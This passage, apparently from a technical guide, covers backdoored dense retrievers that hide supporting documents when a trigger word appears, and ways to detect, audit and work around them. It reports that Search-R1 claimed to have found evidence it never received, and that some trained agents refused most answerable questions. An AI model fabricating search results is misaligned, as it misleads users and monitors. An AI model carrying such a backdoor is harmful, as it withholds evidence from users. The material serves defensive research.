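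In their own training, Yang and colleagues gave a correct answer the full reward of 1 if the agent had retrieved the source and 0.25 if it had not. Correct answers from memory are useful in a general trivia assistant, but tests of whether an agent withstands suppression should report them separately, because they don't show whether the agent found a way to the hidden documents. If the task requires a source, as legal research does, an unsupported answer should count as a failure even when it is correct.

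### How to read a search trace

A trace, the record of one run, should include the user's question, everything the retriever received in each round, the documents it returned, and the agent's reasoning and answer. A log of only the agent's queries is not enough, because the system may have added the original question, with its trigger, to each query.

1. **Mark the supporting documents that reached the agent.** Record the round in which each one first appeared. If there is no list of supporting documents, search the returned passages for the correct answer and read the matches. If the agent received the evidence and still answered wrongly, the retriever is not the main problem.

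2. **Find the source of each new query.** Look for the name or fact that distinguishes it from the previous query. If it came from a returned document, the agent is following a lead. If it first appeared in the agent's reasoning, the agent is testing a guess. If nothing important has changed, the query is a rephrasing, and several in a row suggest that the agent is stuck.

3. **Check that each lead is sound.** In one run that Yang and colleagues published, on an unaltered collection, the question was which company the owner of Indian Mound Cottage had co-founded. An agent picked up the name of the businessman Barry Schwartz from an irrelevant passage, searched for him and answered "Calvin Klein Inc." The owner was in fact William Rockefeller, a co-founder of Standard Oil. The agent had found a new lead, but no document connected it to the cottage.

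4. **Repeat the queries with a trusted retriever.** Use the same collection and K, and send exactly the same inputs. If the trusted retriever returns a supporting document that the suspect one missed, the agent's query was good enough. If neither returns it, the query may be poor or the document may be missing.

5. **Trace the final answer to its first appearance.** If it came from a document, read enough of the passage to confirm that it answers the question. Two agents correctly identified Arthur Lee as the composer of a song, then gave the place where a British politician of the same name had died. If the answer appeared in the reasoning before any document mentioned it, it probably came from memory. A later document may still support it, in which case the agent has verified its guess.

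The written reasoning does not reliably show what caused a query or an answer, because a name may have influenced the model's output before it appeared in the reasoning. Steps 1 and 4 are more dependable because they rely on recorded documents, so a tester with little time should start with them.

Here is an invented trace for the question "In which town did the architect of the Tarnfield Library grow up?" The retriever has a suppression backdoor triggered by the word "architect", and the system adds the question to every query.

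| Round | Agent's query | Documents returned | Source of the query | Result with a trusted retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tarnfield Library architect | Herring recipe, tide table, football fixtures | User's question | Local history page |
| 2 | who designed Tarnfield Library | Tide table, knitting pattern, herring recipe | Rephrasing | Local history page |
| 3 | Ines Mourad childhood | Football fixtures, ferry prices, tide table | Guess from memory | Mourad's biography |

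The agent then correctly answers "Corvenne" and earns an EM score of 1. However, it received no supporting document, and no result contained the architect's name or the town, so the answer probably came from memory. The trusted retriever found a supporting document for all three queries, so the queries were good and the suspect retriever was at fault. If someone had deleted the two pages instead, the trusted retriever would have missed them too.

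## Checking a retriever for a backdoor

A search trace reveals a bad retriever only after a search has gone wrong. An operator can also check a checkpoint before using it, though no available check can prove that it is clean. The most practical approach is to test whether the checkpoint returns the documents it should, and to compare its results with those of an independent retriever. Xu and colleagues tested seven detectors that try to pick out triggered questions, but did not test this kind of audit against their backdoor. Several detectors did well, but on a measure that overstates how useful they would be in practice.

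| Access needed | Check | Tested against the suppression backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher and file history | Signatures, training records | No |
| Returned documents | Comparison with another retriever, questions with known supporting documents | No |
| Returned documents | Stability of results, mixed questions | Yes |
| Query vectors | Stability of vectors, clustering, spectral analysis | Yes |
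| Parameters and gradients | Reconstruction of a possible trigger | Yes |

Someone who runs a downloaded checkpoint has all of this access, though often without a full file history. A customer of a hosted search service may see only the returned documents.

### Where the checkpoint came from

A digital signature lets a user verify that nobody altered a file on its way from the publisher, as *Sentry* (2025) explains. This does not help if the publisher is the attacker, as in this threat model, because the attacker can sign the backdoored file. Liu and Tsai (2026) make the same point in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* about people who compress and republish language models.

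Signatures are more useful against an intruder who uploads a bad version under a trusted name. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face (0.21%). Without a signature, an attacker could submit a change under a real maintainer's name. Any organisation member with write permission could also change all of the organisation's models, so an attacker might need only one stolen account.

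A stricter check is to repeat the publisher's steps and see whether they produce the same file. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed language models, and none contained all the information needed to do this. Even a match would show only that the publisher compressed the model as described. If the original parameters contain a backdoor, the rebuilt file will contain it too.

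For a retriever, the equivalent would be to retrain it on the published data. An attacker could leave the poisoned examples out of that data. The retrained model would then differ from the checkpoint, but training runs on the same data can also differ slightly, so the mismatch would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

An operator who needs a retriever for a specialist field could avoid unknown checkpoints by fine-tuning an established developer's base model in-house. This may not take much compute. Xu and colleagues adapted Contriever to agent-written queries with a single pass through their training data. The operator would still have to trust the base model and the data used for fine-tuning.

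### Comparing results with another retriever

BM25 is a convenient comparison because it ranks documents by their words and has no trained parameters that could hide a backdoor. But two retrievers without backdoors often return different documents, so a mismatch with BM25 doesn't prove that a retriever has one.

A common measure of agreement between two lists of results is the Jaccard score, the number of documents in both lists divided by the number in either. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, compared BM25 with a dense retriever on five question sets. The average score for the top 20 results was between 4.5% and 9.2%, or roughly two or three shared documents. Yet both retrievers worked well on TriviaQA, where BM25 placed a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 76.4% of questions and the dense retriever did so for 78.9%. *Approximate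 Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (2020) similarly found that BM25 retrieved at most a quarter of the documents in dense retrievers' top 100.

Low overlap alone is therefore no reason for alarm, and someone has to look at the documents. In this invented example, an operator runs the question about the Tarnfield Library twice, once with the word "architect" and once with "designer", and compares the top three documents from each search.

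| Word in the question | Suspect retriever | BM25 | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| architect | Herring recipe, tide table, football fixtures | Local history page, library opening hours, article about another library | 0/6 = 0 |
| designer | Local history page, guide to bus routes, town hall history | Local history page, library opening hours, article about another library | 1/5 = 0.2 |

The drop from 0.2 to 0 means little because it comes from one document. With lists of three, the score can only be 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. The subject of the documents is much more informative. When the question contains "architect", the suspect retriever returns nothing about libraries or Tarnfield, while BM25 finds the history page for the same question.

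To do this for many questions, the operator could take a relevant document that BM25 found for each one and look up its rank in the suspect retriever's full ranking. A sound dense retriever might well rank it fourth or fortieth. If these documents are usually in the top 50 but fall below 5,000 whenever the question contains a certain word, that word is worth investigating. This is a proposal, and it may miss a backdoor that moves documents only just out of the results.

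BM25 can support this comparison only when it finds a relevant document itself. It often misses relevant documents that use different words from the question. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) reports that BM25 ranked a correct passage first for only 22.7% of the questions in QASPER, a dataset of questions about research papers.

A second dense retriever may agree with the suspect one more often, which would make a sudden disagreement easier to see. But *Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 text encoders and found that most pairs had a top-10 Jaccard score below 0.5. Agreement on short lists also varied widely, so an operator would need to average over many questions.

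Dense retrievers also tend to fail on the same questions. On the MS MARCO set of web searches, *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) measured a Jaccard score of about 0.5 between different models' hardest 10% of queries, which means any two models shared about two thirds of those queries. Comparing two retrievers reveals nothing about a document they both miss. If the suspect retriever was fine-tuned from a model the operator trusts, that original model is probably the best dense retriever to compare it with, because any difference must come from the fine-tuning.

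An operator could also run BM25 alongside the dense retriever and combine their scores. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested this against planted documents, which are a different attack from a backdoored retriever. On a collection of computer security questions and answers, the planted pair of documents reached the top five results in 38% of 50 attacks with the dense retriever alone and in none with the combined scores. When the attacker tailored the documents to both kinds of search, 20% to 44% of attacks succeeded. On a Wikipedia collection, the planted documents reached the results every time, with or without BM25.

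Thornton first scales both scores to run from 0 to 1 for each query, then calculates

combined score = α × vector score + (1 − α) × BM25 score.

Suppose a backdoor gives the supporting document a vector score of 0 and an irrelevant passage a vector score of 1, while BM25 does the opposite. If the vector score has weight α and BM25 has weight 1 − α, the supporting document scores 1 − α and the irrelevant passage scores α, so the supporting document ranks higher when α is below 0.5. An attacker who controls only the retriever cannot tailor documents to BM25, which should make the combination harder to defeat than it was in Thornton's tests. But irrelevant passages usually share some words with the query, and BM25's top result may not be a supporting document. Nobody has published a test of this combination against a suppression backdoor.

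### Questions with known supporting documents

An operator who already knows which documents should come back can check the retriever without the slow work of comparing lists by eye. The operator can take questions that the suspect retriever handles well, insert one word at a time, and record whether the supporting documents leave the top-K. For a question that needs several documents, losing even one counts as a failure, as in the stricter of the two scores in *RARE* (2026). This test needs no search agent, and because the document vectors stay the same, each trial requires only encoding and running one query.

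Testing a whole vocabulary is feasible. In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) scanned 40 public checkpoints for "sticky tokens", which pull the similarity between two texts towards a typical value when repeated in one of them. For the encoder e5-base, they screened 23,699 tokens on a few sentence pairs each, shortlisted 474 and confirmed 21, including "carpet" and "human".

A similar scan for a trigger might test each token on 20 questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary token pushes the supporting document out of the top-K for 5% of questions and a real trigger does so for 50%. The operator flags any token that hides the document for at least six of the 20 questions. If the results are independent across questions, the operator detects the trigger 98% of the time and flags about eight of the 23,699 ordinary tokens by chance. The scan takes about 474,000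 searches, plus a second test of the flagged tokens.

The effects of real words will vary more. Some words change the meaning of the question, so the right documents should change too. Others distort retrieval even without an attack. Chen and colleagues confirmed 868 sticky tokens across the 40 checkpoints, none of which they suspected of carrying a backdoor. When they inserted such tokens into the texts of a medical search test, the retrieval score of one encoder, sentence-t5-base, fell from 28.64 to 13.65, while ordinary tokens lowered it only to 28.48. With e5-base, sticky tokens made almost no difference on the same test. A word that hides documents is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove a backdoor. Running the same questions through a trusted retriever can rule out a change of meaning.

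The inputs should have the same form as in the deployed system, including the user's question if the system joins it to the agent's query.

A scan of single words will miss triggers that are word combinations, topics or grammar mistakes. Testing every ordered pair of those 23,699 tokens would mean about 562 million combinations. In *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024, previously titled *Whispers in Grammars*), questions without mistakes returned almost none of the planted passages. Carefully edited test questions would not have revealed the backdoor, so real user questions should keep their typing errors.

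### Detectors that look for triggered questions

The seven detectors in *Backdoor in the Loop* look for triggers by scoring each question in a batch, without being given the trigger. Recognising a failed search is a different task, covered in the next section. Xu and colleagues adapted most of the detectors from methods for classifiers, so the results may not apply to the original methods.

Two of the detectors need only the returned documents:

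- **Top-K instability** inserts eight harmless words, such as "please" and "briefly", into the question one at a time and measures how much the top three change. If four of the eight insertions each replace one document, those four have a Jaccard score of 0.5 and the rest have 1, so the average change is 0.25. A trigger may dominate the ranking so strongly that the results hardly move, or it may make them unusually erratic.
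- **The STRIP adaptation** joins the first half of the question to the second halves of eight others and measures how varied the returned documents are. It looks for unusually high or low variety.

Three use the query vectors:

- **The RAP adaptation** inserts the same eight words but measures how far the query vector turns. A question is suspicious if its vector moves much more or much less than is typical.
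- **Activation clustering** splits the vectors into two groups and treats the smaller group as suspicious, on the assumption that triggered questions are rare and resemble one another.
- **Spectral signatures** finds the direction in which the vectors differ most from their average. Questions that lie far along this direction in either sense get a high score.

The adaptations of Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO also need a clean retriever for reference and gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the query vector. They search for an artificial word vector that strongly changes the suspect retriever's query vectors but has less effect on the clean one's. The resulting vector is a reconstruction of a possible trigger, and the detector scores each question by how closely any of its words resembles that vector. Both adaptations use the same code in separate runs, so they do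 not independently confirm each other's results.

Xu and colleagues tested the detectors on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, 30 of which naturally contained the trigger "author". They scored each detector by its separation, which is the distance of its AUROC from 50%, averaged over repeated runs, and ranges from 0 (chance) to 50 (perfect). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered question scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

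| Detector | Access | Separation for the suppression backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Query vectors | 46.53 |
| Top-K instability | Returned documents | 44.63 |
| Activation clustering | Query vectors | 41.22 |
| PICCOLO adaptation | Gradients, clean reference | 39.99 |
| Neural Cleanse adaptation | Gradients, clean reference | 38.23 |
| STRIP adaptation | Returned documents | 20.59 |
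| RAP adaptation | Query vectors | 11.35 |

Tests with more access to the retriever did not separate backdoored checkpoints from clean ones any better. Top-K instability came close to the best result using only lists of retrieved documents, so even a customer of a hosted service could try it. These figures apply to a backdoor the attacker has not tried to hide. Xu and colleagues found that further training by the attacker can weaken these signals while the attack still works, so a low score is poor evidence that a checkpoint is clean.

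Another approach is to examine the model's parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changed a suspect model with how it changed clean ones. At first, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their developers had trained them at a different speed. Rescaling the changes removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that run. An operator would need suitable clean models for comparison. Xu and colleagues did not try this method on their retrievers.

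### Why good separation may not help a defender

Separation is the same whether a detector scores questions with the trigger higher or lower than clean ones. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 90% in one run and 10% in the next, where it usually gives clean questions the higher scores. Its average AUROC is 50%, no better than chance, but its separation is 40. A researcher who knows which questions contain the trigger can see that the second ranking is reversed. A defender doesn't have those labels and would flag the wrong questions in that run.

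In the experiments, detectors sometimes ranked questions the wrong way round. On a set of TriviaQA questions, activation clustering had an average AUROC of 70.02% but a separation of 32.46, which would correspond to an AUROC of 82.46% if every run had ranked the right way round. If all the runs were equally far from 50%, about one in five ranked the wrong way round. In the attack that promotes the Pavia Cathedral article, top-K instability had an AUROC of 16.05%. Triggered questions had more stable results than clean ones, presumably because the article kept its place, so a defender looking for unstable results would have flagged mostly clean questions.

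For the suppression backdoor on MuSiQue, the paper reports separation but not AUROC. The separation of 44.63 for top-K instability could therefore mean that triggered questions had either very unstable or very stable results. A defender could flag both extremes, but this would cause more false alarms.

There is also no matching result for a clean retriever. Questions that contain "author" are often about books, so their vectors may lie close together in any good retriever. Clustering and spectral analysis could separate them from other questions even if the retriever has no backdoor. Xu and colleagues say their test measures separation between questions and does not determine whether a model has a backdoor. Before concluding that a checkpoint has one, an operator should run the same detector on a trusted retriever and see whether the same questions stand out.

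Triggers are also rare, which hurts detection as well as diluting the loss in average accuracy. The TriviaQA set contained eight triggered questions in 1,000. If a detector catches all eight and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the number of false alarms is

0.05 × 992 ≈ 50.

The operator gets about 58 alarms, of which at most eight (14%) are real. In the MuSiQue set, which has 30 triggered questions, at most 38% of alarms would be real. AUROC does not reflect the high share of false alarms because it does not depend on how common the trigger is. Automatically blocking every flagged question would mostly inconvenience users whose questions contained no trigger.

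The alarms could still help an auditor find the trigger. In the TriviaQA example, "author" would appear in eight of the 58 flagged questions and in none of the other 942. Other words will stand out by chance, but the auditor can test each candidate by inserting it into questions with known supporting documents. A weak detector would then shorten the list of words to test. Combining the detector with these tests is also a proposal.

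The 5% threshold is also difficult to choose. For their threshold results, Xu and colleagues set it using the scores of questions they knew to be clean, in the same set they were testing. A defender would have to set it on separate data and might get a different false-alarm rate. The results are also uncertain because there are few triggered questions. Each run scored 872 questions, which would include about seven triggered ones in the TriviaQA set and 26 in the MuSiQue set. Repeating the run 200 times does not make up for this, because it reuses the same questions.

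### Trying to repair a suspect retriever

Xu and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor from a checkpoint whose trigger was "author" by fine-tuning it on 27,500 clean training pairs for 5 to 30 epochs (passes through the data). In a second version, they first pruned the checkpoint by setting the smallest 30% of the weights in its linear layers to zero. The table gives F1 on HotpotQA.

| Treatment | Clean F1 | Triggered F1 |
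|---|---|---|
| None | 53.99 | 25.62 |
| Clean fine-tuning, 5 epochs | 55.51 | 25.46 |
| Pruning, then 20 epochs of fine-tuning | 54.16 | 25.52 |

For each treatment, the table shows the training length that gave the best triggered F1, so these are the most favourable results. Neither treatment repaired the retriever. On TriviaQA, triggered F1 was 47.50 after fine-tuning and 47.64 after pruning, compared with 46.71 for the untreated checkpoint. Clean F1 on HotpotQA improved, so an operator who measures only that could wrongly conclude that the treatment had worked.

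Fine-tuning on clean questions probably fails because they rarely activate the backdoor, so the training does little to change it. Adding the trigger to training questions and pairing them with the right passages might work better, but the operator usually doesn't know the trigger.

Xu and colleagues also tried a defence that adds a known backdoor and then removes it, in the hope of removing the unknown one too. On HotpotQA, triggered F1 fell from 28.07 to 27.54 with one version and to 25.99 with another. The known backdoor was gone when checked on training examples, so removing it does not show that the original is gone. The starting scores are identical to those of the Pavia Cathedral checkpoint, which suggests that the test used that backdoor. If so, it provides little direct evidence about suppression. The researchers adapted the method from image classification and leave open whether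 a better adaptation would work.

Replacing the checkpoint is the safer choice, and it may cost no more than a repair, since both require re-encoding the whole collection.

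## Making a failed search visible and training the agent to respond

No check can prove that a retriever is clean, so an operator also has to prepare for searches that fail. The search tool can return a message saying that it found nothing useful. The operator can also add a keyword search whose failures are easier to recognise, or train the agent to decline when it lacks evidence. In one experiment, a message from the search tool raised average abstention across three models from 24.4% to 83.7%, but the message relied on advance knowledge of which questions had no answer in the index. Detectors without that knowledge do much worse.

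Researchers have tested these measures only with retrievers that had no backdoor. They deleted documents, added false ones or asked ordinary questions, so any claim about how the measures would work against a suppression backdoor is inference.

### A search tool that can refuse

Chandradevan and colleagues put a gate between the retriever and the agent. For each query, the gate either passes on the results or replaces them with a short message. The method changes neither the retriever nor the agent, so it also works with closed models. In the index-hole test, the researchers knew which questions had lost their evidence, so they could set the gate to replace the results of every search for those questions and no others.

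The table shows how often the agents abstained when the evidence was missing, averaged over both question sets and over Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5.

| What the agent received | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Usual results | 24.4% |
| Usual results after a low-confidence warning | 29.2% |
| Usual results, with a system-prompt instruction not to guess | 32.3% |
| Empty list | 79.4% |
| The code NULL_RESULT | 79.5% |
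| The code and an explanation | 83.7% |
| The code, the explanation and advice | 92.5% |

The explanation begins "No reliable results were found for this query" and adds that the index may lack the information. The advice is to consider a different query or answer "unknown".

With the explanation, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. The low-confidence warning did little, apparently because the agent could still see the passages and based its answer on them. Withholding bad passages seems to work much better than warning the agent about them. The agent doesn't need to know about the message beforehand, since mentioning it in the tool's description left Qwen3-8B's abstention rate almost unchanged.

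Haiku's result was weaker than the average. On Natural Questions, with the explanation alone, it abstained on 34.2% of questions, while both Qwen models abstained on more than 90%. Adding the advice raised Haiku's rate to 69.6%.

Under a backdoor, though, the advice could make an agent give up too soon. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B searched 4.12 times on average with the explanation alone and 1.69 times with the advice. It usually answered "unknown" even though it could have tried more queries. That was sensible in this test because the documents were gone. Under a backdoor they are still in the collection, so the explanation would be misleading too. A better message might report that none of the returned documents looks relevant and name a second tool to try, but nobody has tested this wording.

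### Agents that answer anyway

Search-R1 abstained on fewer than 1% of questions after a refusal with the explanation. It searched more and then answered. Its average number of searches rose from 2.9 to 4.6 on Natural Questions and from 3.5 to 5.2 on HotpotQA. In 72% of the wrong answers, it claimed in its reasoning to have found something it had never seen. In one run, it received four refusals and nothing else, then wrote that it had "found out" that Polonius was the father of Laertes. Someone who reads only the agent's reasoning would think the search had worked, so a monitor has to check what the tool returned.

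Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also kept answering. The explanation raised their average abstention rate from 1.4% to 3.2%, and they still answered 39% of the questions correctly from memory. The gate refused every search for these questions, but Opus received a refusal in only 88.3% of its runs on Natural Questions and 82.3% on HotpotQA. In the other runs, it presumably answered without searching and so never saw the search tool's message.

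These two models responded more to the system prompt. Instructing them to answer "unknown" unless the search results supported an answer raised their average abstention rate to 17.3%. For Opus, this removed more correct answers than wrong ones. Sonnet's wrong answers fell more than its correct ones, by 5.0 versus 3.9 points on Natural Questions and 7.4 versus 2.6 points on HotpotQA. Neither model lost accuracy on questions whose evidence was available.

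Chandradevan and colleagues found that adding the instruction to the refusal raised Qwen3-8B's abstention rate slightly, from 90.7% to 95.3% on Natural Questions and from 97.3% to 99.7% on HotpotQA. They did not test the combination on Sonnet or Opus.

### Detecting a failed search

Outside an experiment, the tool has to judge whether a search failed. Chandradevan and colleagues tried several detectors:

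- A **score-based detector** looks for patterns in the retrieval scores, such as a low top score or a small gap between the first and later results. The researchers trained one on BM25 scores and another on similarity scores from an E5 encoder.
- A **cross-encoder** reads the query and a passage together and scores how well they match. The tool refuses if even the best passage scores too low.
- A **language-model judge** (Qwen3-8B) decides whether each passage could support an answer or supply an intermediate name that the query asks for. The tool removes passages that are merely on the right subject, and refuses if none remain.

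The researchers set the thresholds of the score-based detectors so that at most 5% of answerable questions in a separate sample would receive a false refusal. They tested the cross-encoder with limits of 5% and 10%, and set no such limit for the judge.

The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B with the explanatory message. Each cell shows the percentage for Natural Questions, then for HotpotQA. Recall is the share of questions without evidence for which the tool refused at least one search. False refusals are the same measure for answerable questions.

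| Detector | Recall | False refusals | Abstention without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 15.2, 12.3 |
| E5 scores | 13.6, 29.7 | 3.5, 6.3 | 23.3, 25.0 |
| BM25 scores | 16.0, 37.0 | 5.4, 7.0 | 25.7, 25.7 |
| Cross-encoder, 5% limit | 25.7, 39.3 | 4.3, 6.0 | 29.2, 32.0 |
| Cross-encoder, 10% limit | 46.3, 61.0 | 8.2, 11.3 | 45.1, 45.0 |
| Language-model judge | 61.1, 71.0 | 28.4, 34.3 | 53.7, 57.0 |
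| Perfect knowledge | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 90.7, 97.3 |

The judge caught the most failed searches but also refused at least one search for roughly three in ten answerable questions. This barely affected Qwen3-8B's accuracy on those questions, but on HotpotQA it cut Qwen3-32B's from 32.0% to 24.0% and Haiku's from 54.0% to 45.3%. Opus gained 4.3 points on Natural Questions, perhaps because the judge removed distracting passages, but did not gain on HotpotQA.

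An agent that searches more often has more chances to receive a false refusal. If a detector wrongly refuses 2% of queries independently, an agent that searches once gets a false refusal in 2% of runs, while in 11% of runs an agent that searches six times gets at least one. The researchers calibrated their detectors on Qwen3-8B's queries. When Haiku used the BM25 detector, which they had set for 5%, it received false refusals on 13.6% of answerable Natural Questions items. An operator should therefore calibrate a detector on the queries of the agent that will use it.

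An agent may also still answer after receiving a refusal. With the judge, Haiku received at least one refusal on 75.1% of the Natural Questions items without evidence, but its abstention rate rose only from 15.6% to 24.1%. Chandradevan and colleagues conclude that agents that obey refusals mainly need better detectors. That conclusion fits Qwen3-8B well, but on Natural Questions even perfect knowledge raised Haiku's abstention rate to only 34.2%.

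### How a backdoor could affect the detector

A score-based detector may fail if it reads scores from the backdoored retriever. In the earlier Tarnfield Library example, the top score was 0.82 in a normal search and 0.91 when the retriever promoted the herring recipe. A detector that rejects any list with a top score below 0.60 would accept both, and the bad one would look slightly better. Real scores might differ, because the backdoor works as long as irrelevant passages outrank the useful ones, even if their scores are low. Xu and colleagues did not test this kind of detector.

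A cross-encoder or language model that reads the passages does not use the retriever's scores, so it should easily classify a herring recipe as irrelevant to a query about an architect. This could be easier than in the index-hole test, unless the backdoor leaves related passages in the results. The cross-encoder should come from a different source than the retriever, since the retriever's publisher could have tampered with both.

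The detector should judge passages against the agent's current query as well as the user's question. If the user asks where the library's architect grew up, a page naming Ines Mourad as the architect does not answer the question, but the agent needs her name for its next search.

Because triggers are rare, most refusals may still be false alarms, as with the detectors that look for triggered questions. Each false alarm leads to an extra search if the query then goes to an independent search tool, but the agent may miss the answer if it stops at the refusal.

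The refusal log could also suggest words to test with the retriever checks described earlier.

### Keyword search that can come back empty

A dense retriever returns its K nearest documents, however poor the match, while a keyword search with strict conditions can return nothing. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (Zeng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents such a keyword search tool, LogicalRAG. The agent can require a word, exclude one, list alternatives or ask for an exact phrase. The tool finds the documents that meet these conditions, then ranks them with BM25.

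Suppose someone has deleted the local history page from the Tarnfield collection. An agent might send these queries:

1. "Tarnfield Library" AND architect, which returns nothing.
2. "Tarnfield Library" AND (designer OR designed), which also returns nothing.
3. "Tarnfield Library", which returns the opening hours.

The third query confirms that the collection mentions the library under that name. The first two suggest that no document identifies the architect, at least in those words. These results are better evidence that the information is missing than three lists of loosely related passages would be. If a backdoored dense retriever is hiding the page, the first query should still find it, provided the page contains the query's words.

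Zeng and colleagues took 400 questions from each of three question sets and removed their supporting passages. They compared LogicalRAG with a hybrid search that merges BM25 and dense results, using the same agent and search procedure for both. The table gives percentages, with the hybrid search first and LogicalRAG second.

| Questions | Refused to answer | Unsupported wrong answer | Correct anyway |
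|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 91.3, 94.3 | 5.0, 2.8 | 3.8, 3.0 |
| HotpotQA | 66.0, 73.3 | 16.0, 11.0 | 18.0, 15.8 |
| MuSiQue | 72.8, 80.8 | 17.5, 11.0 | 9.8, 8.3 |
| Average | 76.7, 82.8 | 12.8, 8.3 | 10.5, 9.0 |

The average refusal rate rose by 6.1 points, with a margin of error of about three points if the runs are treated as independent. Zeng and colleagues attribute the rise to clearer search failures. They do not report refusal rates for questions whose evidence was available, so LogicalRAG might also make the agent refuse more often in general. Accuracy on answerable questions suggests that this effect is not large, at least on a large Wikipedia collection, where accuracy was 71.7% with LogicalRAG and 71.6% with the hybrid search.

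Even with hybrid search, this agent refused far more often than the index-hole agents did with their usual results, where the highest rate was 41.3%, for Qwen3-32B on HotpotQA. Zeng and colleagues do not explain the difference, but their procedure is a likely cause. Their agent, Qwen3.5-Plus, first plans what evidence it needs and can then check the results against that plan. It also made 3.55 hybrid searches per question when the evidence was available, while Qwen3-8B made fewer than 1.4 in the index-hole test. A more capable model is not enough by itself, since Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardly ever abstained. Differences in prompts, questions and collections could also contribute.

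Like plain BM25, LogicalRAG has no trained parameters that could contain a backdoor, but it can miss a document that uses different words from the query. It also depends on the agent to write good queries. With the small Qwen3.5-4B model, its average accuracy was three points below the hybrid search's, though the gap closed with Qwen3.5-Plus.

Building the keyword index for the large Wikipedia collection took 1.27 hours, compared with 52 hours for the hybrid system. An operator could keep the dense retriever and offer keyword search as a second tool. Zeng and colleagues suggest that giving an agent both might improve accuracy but did not test this.

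### Why exact-match training encourages guessing

Better search tools may not help an agent whose training taught it to guess. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and a wrong answer costs λ points. If the agent has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ = p(1 + λ) − λ.

Answering therefore beats abstaining only when

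p > λ / (1 + λ).

An exact-match reward has λ = 0, so the threshold is also zero. An agent with a 30% chance of being right expects 0.3 points from a guess, and even a 1% chance makes guessing worthwhile. If λ = 1, the threshold is 50%. The same agent expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points from guessing and should abstain.

Yang and colleagues use this result to explain why Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate fell from 47% to 3–14%, as reported earlier. The rate fell even though the prompt explicitly allowed the model to abstain.

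Some training methods also cancel out the size of the penalty. The standard version of GRPO, a common method, samples several attempts at a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of six attempts abstain and the other four are wrong, each abstention scores +1.41 and each wrong answer −0.71, whether the penalty λ is 0.1 or 10.

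This made the agent far too cautious. With λ = 0.1, it abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. Yang and colleagues left out the division in their own method so that λ would keep its intended effect.

### Training on missing evidence

Their method, EchoSpec, has two stages. In the first, a larger model receives hints about which articles to find and produces example search sessions. The researchers keep sessions in which the model reaches the source and answers correctly, and sessions in which the source is missing and the model abstains after at least three searches. They then remove the hints and train the smaller agent on these sessions.

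In the second stage, the agent practises with the original collection and with altered versions. The researchers delete or edit the source in some altered versions, and add copies of the source or repeated claims in others. The penalty λ is 0.1, and the agent earns a full point for abstaining when the source is missing. It also gets a bonus for retrieving the source and the pages that lead to it, regardless of its answer.

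With λ = 0.1, the answering threshold is only 9% when the agent has retrieved the source. If the source is available but not retrieved, a correct answer earns 0.25 points and the threshold rises to 0.1 / (0.25 + 0.1) = 29%. An agent that suspects the source is missing altogether has a stronger reason to abstain, because abstaining could earn the full point.

Deleting the evidence raised the trained Llama-3.1-8B's abstention rate by 27.5 points, but it raised the trained Qwen2.5-7B's by only about 10, from 27.8% to 37.6%. Qwen's increase is no larger than the upper end of the range for models without EchoSpec. The training helped Qwen find more sources and answer more questions correctly, but barely improved the model's ability to recognise missing evidence. The Llama result is less certain because it comes from one training run, while the Qwen figures are averages of three.

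The trained agents also refuse some ordinary questions that less cautious agents answer correctly. Across seven standard question sets, the trained Qwen agent refused about 26% of questions, and Search-R1, which nearly always answers, got 22% of those right. The trained agent's exact match over all questions was lower than Search-R1's (34.9% against 38.4%), but it was correct more often when it did answer (47.1% against 38.4%). The trained Llama agent refused 34% of questions, and a version trained with exact-match rewards answered about 20% of those correctly.

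### Rewards that depend on the question

Abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL) rewards abstention more on questions that the model usually gets wrong. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, first measure the model's success rate p on each training question. The basic reward for abstaining is then

1 − p^γ,

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1. Lower values encourage the agent to answer. Suppose the model gets a question right 30% of the time. With γ = 1, abstaining earns 0.7 points, more than the 0.3 expected from answering. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns only 0.21, so answering is better. The training also lowers the reward when the agent refuses too often across a batch of questions and raises it when the agent refuses too rarely.

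A fixed reward for abstention worked much less well. When the researchers trained an agent from scratch and gave it 0.05 points for each abstention, it refused 99.9% of questions. The GRPO calculation described above may explain this, since Zhang and colleagues also rescale rewards within each group. If all the other attempts in a group fail, even a tiny reward for abstaining can become a strong training signal.

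In their main comparison, the researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B on example searches from a larger model. Each cell in the table has two percentages, the first for training without an abstention reward and the second for AWA-RL with γ = 0.2.

| Questions | Correct | Refused | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 39.2, 39.5 | 0.3, 13.7 | 39.3, 45.8 |
| HotpotQA | 67.4, 68.4 | 0.3, 9.7 | 67.6, 75.7 |
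| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.1, 50.8 | 3.0, 34.1 | 60.9, 77.1 |
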